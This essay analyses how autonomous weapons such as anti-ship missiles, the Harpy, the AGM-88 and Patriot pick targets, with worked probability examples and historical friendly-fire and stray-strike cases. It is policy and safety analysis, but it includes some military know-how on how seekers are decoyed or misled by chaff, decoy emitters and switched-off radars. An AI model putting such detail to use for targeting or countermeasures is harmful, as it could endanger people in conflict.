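A threshold also doesn't determine which ship to attack when several pass it. A natural rule is to attack the one with the highest score. Suppose the threshold is 70, the cruiser scores 90 and a nearby tanker scores 75. The tanker is in the match set, so the description is ambiguous, but the missile will hit the cruiser. If the cruiser steams out of view before the missile arrives, the tanker becomes the best match even though its score hasn't changed, and the missile will hit it.

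### The arithmetic of a moving target

All the numbers in this example are invented, apart from the geometry. A patrol aircraft sees an enemy cruiser and then loses it. The missile reaches the spot 40 minutes after the sighting. At 30 knots the cruiser can have gone 20 nautical miles in any direction, so it may be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × 20² ≈ 1,257 square nautical miles

Suppose there is one other ship per 100 square nautical miles, which makes about 12.6 in the circle, and that the seeker has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting each of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

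1 − 0.99^12.57 ≈ 12 per cent

The 12 per cent figure is the chance that the description is ambiguous, and the chance that the missile hits the wrong ship can be lower. If the missile attacks the first match it finds, always recognises the cruiser, and is equally likely to come across it early or late in the search, it will reach the cruiser before the false match half the time, so the chance of a wrong strike is about 6 per cent. If it fails to recognise the cruiser, it keeps searching among the other ships, and the chance rises to 12 per cent.

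Now suppose another aircraft finds the cruiser again and sends the missile its new position four minutes before arrival. The cruiser can move only 2 miles before the missile arrives. The circle shrinks to 12.57 square nautical miles and contains, on average, about an eighth of one other ship. The chance of a false match falls to about 0.13 per cent. Making the information ten times fresher reduces the risk almost a hundredfold, because the area grows with the square of the time.

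An update also changes what the threshold has to do. The next table adds a lower and a higher threshold to the same example, again with invented rates.

| Match threshold | Chance of accepting the cruiser | Chance of accepting each other ship | At least one false match, position 40 minutes old | At least one false match, position 4 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 48% | 0.64% |
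| Middle | 90% | 1% | 12% | 0.13% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.013% |

With the old position, getting the risk down to about 1 per cent requires the high threshold, which misses the cruiser four times in ten. With the new position, even the low threshold gives about half that risk, and it misses the cruiser one time in a hundred. On these numbers, a navy that wants both fewer wrong strikes and fewer misses should spend its money on finding the ship again rather than on a stricter seeker.

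The search area has to allow for the ship's movement since the last sighting, which may be well before launch. A missile flying at 600 knots covers 200 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so the 40 minutes in the example could be 20 minutes between sighting and launch plus 20 minutes of flight. A search pattern based only on the time since launch, as Work describes for the old Tomahawk, would then cover a circle with a radius of 10 miles instead of 20. This is a quarter of the area, and the cruiser could easily be outside it. If it is, every match in the smaller circle is false, even though that circle would look safer because it contains fewer other ships.

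A commander who has no update but knows roughly where the ship is heading can sometimes shrink the area. If the ship stays within 30 degrees either side of its last course, the circle becomes a wedge one-sixth the size, and the chance of a false match drops from 12 to about 2 per cent. But a captain who has noticed the patrol aircraft has good reason to turn, which could take the ship outside the wedge.

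The weakest assumptions here are the 1 per cent rate and the independence of the errors. If the library misidentifies one container ship as a cruiser, it will probably misidentify others of the same design, and those ships may work the same route. Traffic also clusters in shipping lanes and near ports. The example is therefore a guide to how the risk changes with time, but not to how large it is for any real missile.

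Updating the ship's position requires somebody to find the ship again and a working link to the missile, but one of the LRASM's selling points is that it needs reconnaissance and links less than older weapons do. The better link planned for the C-3 version should help. A commander could also require the missile to ditch in the sea unless it has received a position within the last ten minutes. That would keep the search area small, but it would also let the enemy defeat the missile by jamming the link, so a navy that expects jamming is unlikely to accept it.

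### The *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. The missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry helicopters and supplies. Twelve men died.

In a written parliamentary answer for the British government (Hansard, 1983), the minister Peter Blaker said that the missiles had been fired at the carrier battle group, which included HMS *Hermes* and HMS *Invincible*. The ships took standard protective measures, including firing chaff, clouds of metallic strips that produce false radar echoes. The missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was "at the edge of their search area".

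*Atlantic Conveyor*, an online history of the ship, reconstructs the last moments in more detail. The missiles passed behind the frigate *Ambuscade*, apparently discarded a false target there and searched for a new one. The *Hermes* was ahead of them, coming bow-on out of her chaff. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was in the middle of a turn and almost side-on, so she would have been the larger radar target. Some of this is inference, since nobody could observe what the seekers detected, but it fits the official answer. If it is right, a merchant ship looked like a better target than an aircraft carrier because of the angle from which the missiles happened to approach.

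Neither account mentions a fault in the missiles. The *Atlantic Conveyor* fitted the description "a large ship around here", and if the seekers were built to home on a large echo in a given area, they did so. Being deceived by chaff is a malfunction only if the specification required the seekers to resist it.

The *Atlantic Conveyor* was a false match if the Argentine pilots meant to hit a carrier, but not if they were content with any large ship in the British force. Her cargo of military helicopters made her a valuable target. British documents can't establish what the pilots wanted, though the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands*, a declassified report sent from the carrier *Hermes*, describes the missiles as fired at the *Hermes*, according to its catalogue entry.

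The chaff probably made matters worse for the container ship. It hid the warships from the missiles' seekers, but the missiles kept flying and went on to the next candidate. Any defence that decoys a missile can endanger nearby ships in this way. A modern threat library might have rejected a container ship as a target, which is a real argument for missiles like the LRASM. But the library would have to work amid decoys and jamming, and the live tests up to 2024 had not included realistic threats.

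### The *Jagvivek*, 1988

The second case took place in peacetime, on a practice range. On 12 December 1988 an American F/A-18 from the carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile, which carried no explosive, at a hulk off Hawaii. The missile struck the Indian merchant ship *Jagvivek* instead, tore into the superstructure near the radio room and killed a crewman.

*Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reports that the pilot launched the missile from too far away to see either ship. The Navy had closed the missile range, which covered several thousand square miles of ocean, and had issued a notice about the exercise four days before. A spokesman said that surveying the area for ships before firing was standard practice and that it would be "difficult to believe" nobody had done so. The captain of the *Jagvivek*, P.M. Mirchandani,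 said that he had followed a course the missile range gave him and that, 40 minutes before the missile hit, the range had told him he was out of the danger area.

In a statement quoted in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988), the Navy said the missile passed close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile's seeker to guide on it instead of the original target". On the facts it gave, nothing malfunctioned, because the missile was sent after a ship in a certain area of sea and found one. The Navy made this statement within a day or so, before its inquiry had reported, so a technical fault remains possible.

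The Navy gave the Harpoon's range as 65 miles and its speed as 684 miles an hour, so the flight lasted less than six minutes. A hulk doesn't move far in that time, so an updated position for it would have changed nothing. The ship that moved was the freighter, which nobody was aiming at. At an assumed speed of 15 knots, a freighter covers 10 nautical miles in 40 minutes, so even if the range staff were right to tell Mirchandani that he was clear, somebody needed to check again before the pilot fired.

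## A radar known only by its signal

An air-defence radar has to transmit to do its job, and a receiver many miles away can pick up the signal. Anti-radiation weapons home in on that signal ("radiation" here means radio waves). The person who launches one may never have seen the radar and, if the weapon is an Israeli Harpy, may not know where the radar is or whether it exists.

### How the Harpy attacks

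The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle for a long time before attacking. Sari describes how it works, drawing on the manufacturer's account. The crew programs in an area before launch, and the Harpy flies there and circles while its receiver searches for radar signals. Its software compares any signal the receiver detects with a stored library of signals from known hostile air-defence systems. If the signal matches, the Harpy dives at the transmitter and destroys it. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

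The attacker loses less than it might seem when a Harpy breaks off its attack. Air forces use the Harpy to stop enemy radars from guiding missiles at their aircraft, and a radar that has switched off can't guide anything, so a Harpy circling above a silent radar still serves part of its purpose. An anti-ship missile that rejects a doubtful match, by contrast, may let a cruiser escape.

IAI has given conflicting accounts of how much a person does after launch. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, quotes emails of June 2015 in which the company said there was always a "man-in-the-loop" when a target was acquired, and that its current systems had no loitering mode. He contrasts these claims with IAI's promotional material, which describes the Harpy as loitering for many hours and attacking autonomously. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation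 Loitering Munition* (2025) calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Sales copy is weak evidence of how well a weapon works, but IAI would have little reason to call the Harpy fully autonomous if a crew had to approve each target.

The Harpy can also fly missions of up to nine hours, according to *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a product page from Palladyne AI, IAI's American partner. A radar that transmits for a single minute while the Harpy is overhead can be in the match set.

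### What people fix and what the weapon settles

According to Sari, people do four things before launch. They choose the area, decide that active hostile air-defence radars are a category of lawful target, assemble the library of signals that represents this category, and set how certain a match has to be. The Harpy then detects which signals are present and determines whether one matches well enough, and so which radar it destroys. Saxon describes the decision to launch as the last human decision, and it isn't a judgement about any particular target.

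An anti-radiation missile such as the American AGM-88 can carry out a narrower task. A pilot fires it at a radar that someone has already found and chosen, and its seeker only has to guide it there.

Sari still puts the Harpy at the conservative end of autonomous weapons, for two reasons. It confirms its target by the hostile emission that defines the category, rather than using appearance as a proxy. It also strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it doesn't have to track one chosen object among others.

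The second reason holds up well, but the first is a little too generous. The category is *hostile* radars in use, and the receiver can detect only that a radar of a certain type is in use. Somebody inferred the hostility from the type when they filled the library. If *L* is the library and *c* the match threshold, the Harpy's match set is roughly

*M* = {*x* in *A* : during *T*, *x* transmits a signal that scores at least *c* against an entry in *L*}

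The owner of the radar does not appear in this condition, and neither do its surroundings.

### Why a signal is a precise description

Within those limits, a radar signal is one of the best target descriptions available. Radars differ in frequency, in the length and spacing of their pulses, and in how the beam sweeps the sky. A radar that guides missiles must track fast aircraft closely, so its signal usually differs from that of an airport or weather radar. Buses, barns and cruise liners don't emit a similar signal.

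The signal is also evidence that the radar is working, because a wrecked radar doesn't transmit. A camera, by contrast, may not be able to tell a working tank from a wrecked one.

Errors can still come from the library. If an enemy radar is missing from it, the Harpy will overlook that radar. But if someone enters a civilian radar's signal by mistake, the Harpy will attack any radar of that type in the area, even if its receiver is working correctly.

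It also matters whether the library lists hostile signals or friendly ones. Some accounts of the Harpy say that it checks whether a signal is friendly and attacks if it isn't. A weapon built that way would treat a new airport radar that nobody has recorded as a target, whereas one with a list of hostile signals would not. Sari's account, which follows the manufacturer's, describes a list of hostile signals. That is the safer design and probably the one the current weapon uses.

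An enemy can also imitate a radar with a decoy transmitter. The attacker loses only a weapon if the decoy is in an empty field, but the false match could kill people if the decoy is beside an apartment block.

### Who owns it and what it stands on

The signal identifies a type of radar, but armies on opposite sides sometimes use the same type. Russia and Ukraine, for instance, both operate versions of the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system. A library entry for a shared type will match both sides' radars, and deleting it will keep the weapon from attacking either side's. Recordings of individual transmitters can sometimes distinguish one side's radars from the other's.

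Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons. He gives an example of the other gap in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider. A pilot believes an enemy radar is ahead and launches a missile. After some distance the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, with no human supervision after launch. Horowitz adds that the radar may be on top of a school or a hospital.

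His point was that armed forces have used such missiles since the 1980s and that they are generally more accurate than earlier weapons; he was not arguing against them. Although he calls them semi-autonomous and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that a broad definition of autonomous weapons includes anti-radiation missiles, the danger to the school is the same under either label.

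### A wrong target and harm around a right one

Suppose the radar on the school roof belongs to the enemy and is guiding missiles. The commander wanted to destroy enemy radars, so this one is in the intended set. If every other match in the area is also an enemy radar, the description is unambiguous, even though the strike may kill children in the classrooms below.

A strike on an airport radar would be a different mistake, because the commander never wanted to destroy that object. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether the commander would still want the object destroyed if nobody were near it. The commander would still want the radar on the roof destroyed, but not the airport radar, so only the radar on the roof is an intended target, and the harm around it is unintended.

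The test covers only wrong targets. This is a serious limitation, but if it counted all unwanted harm, it would no longer be a test of descriptions. The harm around a radar, for example, depends heavily on the size of the explosion. The AGM-88A carries a 145-pound warhead, according to the Los Angeles Times, while IAI lists a 7-kilogram (about 15-pound) warhead for the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy. Both weapons could attack the same radar using the same signal.

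A commander can make the test account for the school by intending a narrower set of targets from the start, such as "enemy radars with no civilian building within 100 metres". The radar on the school's roof is then outside the intended set, and a description by signal alone becomes ambiguous. But this protects the school only if a person or a sensor checks for buildings, which a radar receiver cannot do.

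Adding a place to the description helps with both problems. AIN's *Raytheon HDAM Takes HARM New Heights* (2008) reports that the standard AGM-88 has a highly sensitive seeker and will target radars over a wide area. An upgrade with satellite navigation lets users confine attacks to a chosen zone or rule out particular places. In *HARM Upgrade Live Fire Success*, the US Navy's NAVAIR says the purpose is to spare non-military targets and friendly forces. AFCEA gives the example of a newer anti-radiation missile attacking targets on one side of a road while avoiding a hospital on the other.

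An exclusion zone around the school removes the radar on its roof from the match set, but somebody has to know that the school is there. The zone also gives the enemy a reason to put radars next to schools. Another remedy is to have an operator look at the roof before the strike. The Mini Harpy allows this because it has a camera as well as a radar receiver, and an optional mode with a person in control. It can also abort an attack and attack again.

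### The Patriot radar near Najaf, 2003

On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the radar of an American Patriot air-defence battery locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an AGM-88 missile and damaged the radar. US Central Command reported no American casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. An unnamed US defence official, quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), called the strike a mistake and said the crew escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the main battery.

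The missile hit the radar that had locked on to the aircraft. The signal didn't disappear, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the missile matched the wrong signal. The description was at fault, because "a radar that is about to guide a missile at me" fitted an American battery as well as an Iraqi one.

The Patriot was a false match if the pilot meant to hit an Iraqi radar, but not if the pilot meant to stop whatever was about to shoot. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* thought the pilot probably knew that a missile radar was tracking the aircraft but may have taken it for an Iraqi one. The expert added that the pilot "did the right thing", which makes sense if the pilot meant to stop the threat, especially as a Patriot had shot down a British jet the day before.

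As in the bombing of the Chinese embassy, someone singled out one object and may have been wrong about what it was. But the planners in 1999 had time to check other sources, while the pilot had seconds and perhaps little to go on except the signal. A better seeker would have hit the same radar, because the information the pilot needed was held by other people. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on allied crews who, when a Patriot locked on to them, frantically called radar control planes to get the battery to break its lock.

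### The house near Sofia, 1999

On the evening of 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an AGM-88 missile destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, in neighbouring Bulgaria. No one was hurt. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said the next day that a Yugoslav radar had locked on to a NATO jet, the jet had fired in self-defence, and the missile had strayed after the radar was switched off.

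Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* speculated that Yugoslav forces had deliberately provoked the shot near the border and then turned the radar off, leaving the missile with no signal to follow, so that it flew on to the end of its range. The trap is only a guess, since NATO was still investigating, but NATO itself reported the loss of the signal. Other weapons also strayed over the border. A British minister said in a written answer (Hansard, 7 June 1999) that six missiles fell on Bulgaria during the conflict, and that NATO had admitted its aircraft fired five of them in error.

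If NATO's account is right, the missile went astray because the signal it was following stopped. That signal came from the Yugoslav radar, which fitted the description. The house transmitted nothing, so it did not match the description. If the missile had turned towards a Bulgarian airport radar instead, that would have been a false match.

This exposes a gap in the test, which covers everything a weapon accepts as a target but not where the weapon lands after losing its target. Calling the Sofia strike a malfunction closes the gap only if the specification required the missile to do something safer when the signal stopped. If the specification let it fly on, the missile destroyed a house even though the description was unambiguous and the missile worked as specified.

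Designers therefore have to decide separately what a weapon does after it loses its target. The Harpy breaks off its attack. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, an AGM-88 fired at a radar whose position is already known destroys itself to avoid friendly casualties if the radar goes silent before the missile can lock on. FlightGlobal's *Raytheon's HCSM anti-radiation missile upgrade* describes a later version that uses satellite and inertial navigation to stay on target even if the radar switches off. This version would probably have spared the house near Sofia. But once the signal is gone, it is attacking coordinates, and the crew of a mobile radar may have switched it off to drive it away.

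## Friendly aircraft that matched the description of a missile

Air-defence radar crews know that an anti-radiation missile can home in on their radar's signal, and they have very little time to stop one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system twice fired at what their screens showed as an incoming missile, and each time destroyed a friendly aircraft, killing three airmen in total. British and American investigators published enough detail to distinguish the faults from the cases where the weapon worked as specified but the target description also fitted friendly aircraft.

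### How a track became a missile

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two soldiers watch the screens. The radar follows an object and records its height, speed and path as a track. Software compares the track with stored profiles and displays a symbol for the type it matches, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile (which climbs high and then falls at up to several times the speed of sound) or an anti-radiation missile.

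Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that should keep them out of the match set. A ground station transmits a coded query, and a working transponder with the right code replies automatically. Armed forces call this identification friend or foe (IFF). For anti-radiation missiles, the match set was therefore roughly

*M* = {*x* in *A* : during *T*, *x* flies like an anti-radiation missile and sends no valid reply}

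A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weak evidence that it is hostile, because neither a missile nor a friendly jet whose transponder has lost power will reply.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened after the software classified a track. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the weapon fires only if the crew authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it. The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, but this guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it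 against Iraqi Scud missiles.

A crew that doubted a symbol could query the transponder, ask battalion headquarters what other radars showed, open a page of data with the object's speed, or wait to see whether the track changed. The RAF's board of inquiry into the first loss said the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than 10 seconds. The board's figure is more likely to be right, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

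### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings on the loss of an RAF Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 02:48 local time, the pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They got no response to a transponder query. The crew fired, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

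The crew had followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The American investigation agreed and, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found no negligence. The crew meant to destroy a hostile missile, so the Tornado was a false match.

The missile criteria are the clearest case of an ambiguous description. The board found that the criteria in Patriot's computer were "very broad" because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. A Tornado starting its descent towards the air base met them. The software applied the criteria correctly, so the match was not a malfunction. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Covering missiles that Iraq did not have made a false match more likely and gave the crew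 no extra protection in this war. Broad criteria do have a purpose, because a battery may have to fight anywhere and a missile missing from its list could kill the crew.

The Tornado's transponder did have a fault. The board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission, although ground staff had tested it before the engines started. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The board ruled out the possibility that the navigator had switched it off.

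However, the broken transponder belonged to the aircraft, and the test excuses only departures of the *weapon* from its specification. The Patriot was built to treat a silent aircraft that flew like a missile as a missile, and it did so. Even if the transponders count as part of the weapon, because it can't exclude friendly aircraft without them, failures within the expected rate count against the description under the strict reading of "malfunction", and people expected these failures. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense, found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, "performed very poorly" in the war and had done so in many training exercises.

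All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. A missing code is an error in the description, like a radar missing from a library of friendly signals. The RAF board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. If the power failure disabled every mode of the transponder, though, loading the codes would not have saved this aircraft.

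The weapon and the crew did what the Army had prepared them to do, but the crew's procedures made the broad criteria more dangerous. According to the board, the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The aircraft fitted the description for only part of its descent, so requiring a longer match might have excluded it, but would also have left less time to stop a real missile.

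The last main finding was that the battery was isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from the network, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The board thought that a better-informed crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a transponder reply. The rules allowed an isolated battery to defend itself, so the target description had to work without a network link. The missing link would have been a malfunction if the specification had required one before firing.

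Early reports partly blamed the airmen. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said the Tornado had reportedly failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The board found that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures, but that these were written without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

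Ten days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from the area of Karbala in central Iraq. According to the official summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's position. Each report made the others seem more credible. Two Patriot missiles destroyed the jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

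The summary doesn't explain how anyone could mistake an aircraft for a much faster ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the missile on the screen did not exist, and investigators later attributed its track to electromagnetic interference between radars. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check the target again before firing. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and a ready launcher fired by itself.

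According to the official summary, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley's account is closer to the one in *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had been with the same battalion before and during the invasion. Like Hawley, Riggs's unnamed sources said that an order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch. They said the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so some of this will probably never be settled.

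Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested how two radars might create a missile between them. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. In Postol, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, a pulse from one Patriot radar bounces off an aircraft and reaches another Patriot radar, which treats it as a late echo of its own pulse. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond would make the object seem farther away by about

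300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2 = 15 km

A point farther out along the same upward line of sight is also higher. As the aircraft moves, this false target can seem to fall with the height, speed and steepness of a ballistic missile. The paper is a guess, as its title indicates, but Hawley's later account of interference is consistent with it. If Postol is right, the agreement between batteries did very little to confirm the track, because pointing several radars at the same aircraft produced it.

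A false track also complicates the test, because there is no object to put in the match set. According to Hawley, the aircraft entered the set later, when the interceptor's own seeker searched for the ballistic missile near the end of the interceptor's flight. The F/A-18 was close enough for the seeker to find it instead. The aircraft did not have to resemble a ballistic missile, because the seeker accepted it as the object there.

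Whether this was a malfunction depends on the specification, which is not public. If it required Patriot radars to work near one another without creating false tracks, the radar malfunctioned and the test does not apply. If it allowed for some false tracks, the loss counts against the description. The behaviour was not new. Riggs repeatedly saw false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion, and an internal Army report he cites found that a battery in Jordan had had the same problem, but units in Kuwait had not heard about it. Hawley adds that a series of earlier tests had shown misclassified tracks, but this information was never included in operator training.

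According to Riggs, the other F/A-18 also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screen of a battery about 100 miles farther south. Officers there had orders to launch, but they had time to wait and examine the flight data, so the aircraft survived. The next day, while the battery near Karbala was out of contact with the command centre, its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had the authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system.

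### A few missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. It put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews chose not to engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they would land. Including them lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1, which makes little difference to the argument.

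By Hawley's count, US Patriot units engaged only 11 objects in the whole war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is a much lower rate, about one in 20,000. The two rates differ so widely because the intended targets were rare.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Imagine 40,000 friendly tracks and 10 hostile missiles. The weapon wrongly accepts one friendly track in 10,000 and correctly accepts 95 per cent of the missiles. On average this gives

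40,000 × 1/10,000 = 4 false matches

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true matches

4 ÷ (4 + 9.5) ≈ 30 per cent

So when the missile symbol appears, there is a 30 per cent chance that the object is friendly, even though the weapon classifies 99.99 per cent of friendly tracks correctly. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a false-match rate of about one in 400,000. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

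| Case | False matches | True matches | Share of matches that are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 1,000 hostile missiles instead of 10 | 4 | 950 | 0.4% |
| Ten times as many friendly aircraft fail to answer the transponder query | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| A further check rejects 90% of false matches and 5% of true ones | 0.4 | 9.0 | 4% |

With 1,000 missiles, a crew would be right to trust the symbol. The Defense Science Board similarly said that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not the war the crews were fighting. However, the larger attack doesn't make any friendly aircraft safer. The expected number of false matches is still four, and the description is just as ambiguous. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is about 98 per cent in both cases.

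The row on transponders assumes that the software can wrongly accept only aircraft that don't answer, so ten times as many silent aircraft produce ten times as many false matches. The last row assumes that the further check's mistakes are unrelated to those of the original classification. Looking up an object's speed might come close to meeting that assumption if the radar is following a real aircraft. It would help much less with a ghost whose apparent speed is also false, and checking with another radar affected by the same interference might not help at all.

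The example also counts each friendly track only once. The Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units could each observe many of the same flights, so there may have been millions of opportunities for error. An error rate of one in 10,000 observations would then have produced hundreds of false matches.

### What changed, and whether it worked

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. According to Hawley, Patriots launched nothing more in that war. This is poor evidence that the rule worked, because the Iraqis fired no more ballistic missiles either. Hawley also thought that approval would often come too late for a battery to stop a missile. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

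Other changes dealt with the transponders and the airspace. The RAF commander who reviewed the board's findings recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations by May 2004. The Defense Science Board wanted Mode 4 repaired and also wanted safe return corridors, which protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed as long as the crew on the ground knows where the corridor is and the pilot stays in it. An Army briefing quoted by Government Executive also favoured such procedures and urged commanders to avoid isolated batteries.

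The Army also worked on the weapon. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio for battalion command centres and software that was better at identifying and classifying objects and at matching tracks from different sensors. In 2006 the Army tested a larger software update, PDB-6, together with a new coordination centre meant to give the people making firing decisions more complete information.

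*Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, a Pentagon test report for fiscal year 2007, found that Patriot exchanged information with other systems markedly better than in 2002. But Hawley, who helped evaluate the PDB-6 test, reported that simulated friendly losses like those of 2003, and the conditions that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test report also recommended upgrading the simulators to model IFF. Without IFF, those trials could show less about how well Patriot excluded friendly aircraft.

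Training improved more slowly. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But in its report for fiscal year 2013, DOT&E wrote that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. It also repeated earlier requests for exercises with many different aircraft and a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target. Five years later, DOT&E reported on another update, PDB-8, which was designed to improve identification, reduce false tracks and use a newer form of IFF called Mode 5. It judged PDB-8's overall effectiveness comparable to or better than its predecessor's, but put the details in a classified report. There is no public estimate of how often a current Patriot would classify a friendly aircraft as a missile.

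Later losses involved other weapons, so they don't settle the question. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* points to a Kuwaiti fighter, not a Patriot. In a closer parallel, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, as The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) recounts. The ship's carrier group was under threat from Houthi missiles and drones, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the crew had mistaken friendly aircraft for an anti-ship cruise missile.

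## Vehicles and aircraft recognised by a drone's camera

A Patriot crew identified an approaching object mainly by its height, speed and path. A camera captures far more detail. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the small computers that process the pictures in some Russian drones cost only a few hundred dollars.

Drones use cameras to find targets in two ways. An operator can mark a particular object on a screen, and the drone then follows it even if the radio link fails. Alternatively, the drone can search without an operator's mark for anything that resembles a class of objects it has learned from examples. Jamming pushes armies from the first method to the second, because a drone that has lost its link can't show an operator anything to mark.

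### How a tracker follows a marked object

The drone receives the operator's choice as a box around part of one video frame. Tracking software stores the contents of the box, either as a small picture or as measurements of edges, colours and textures. In the next frame, a typical tracker predicts where the object should be from its recent motion, compares patches of the image around that point with what it has stored, and moves the box to the best match. It usually updates what it has stored as well, because a lorry that is 20 pixels wide at a kilometre is 200 pixels wide at 100 metres and looks different.

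The tracking software does not need to recognise a lorry to follow one. An operator can therefore draw a box around anything, but nothing checks whether the box still contains what the operator marked. The tracker follows whatever is near the expected position and most resembles what was in the box a moment ago, so it stays on the lorry the operator meant only while that lorry is in view and nothing similar comes close.

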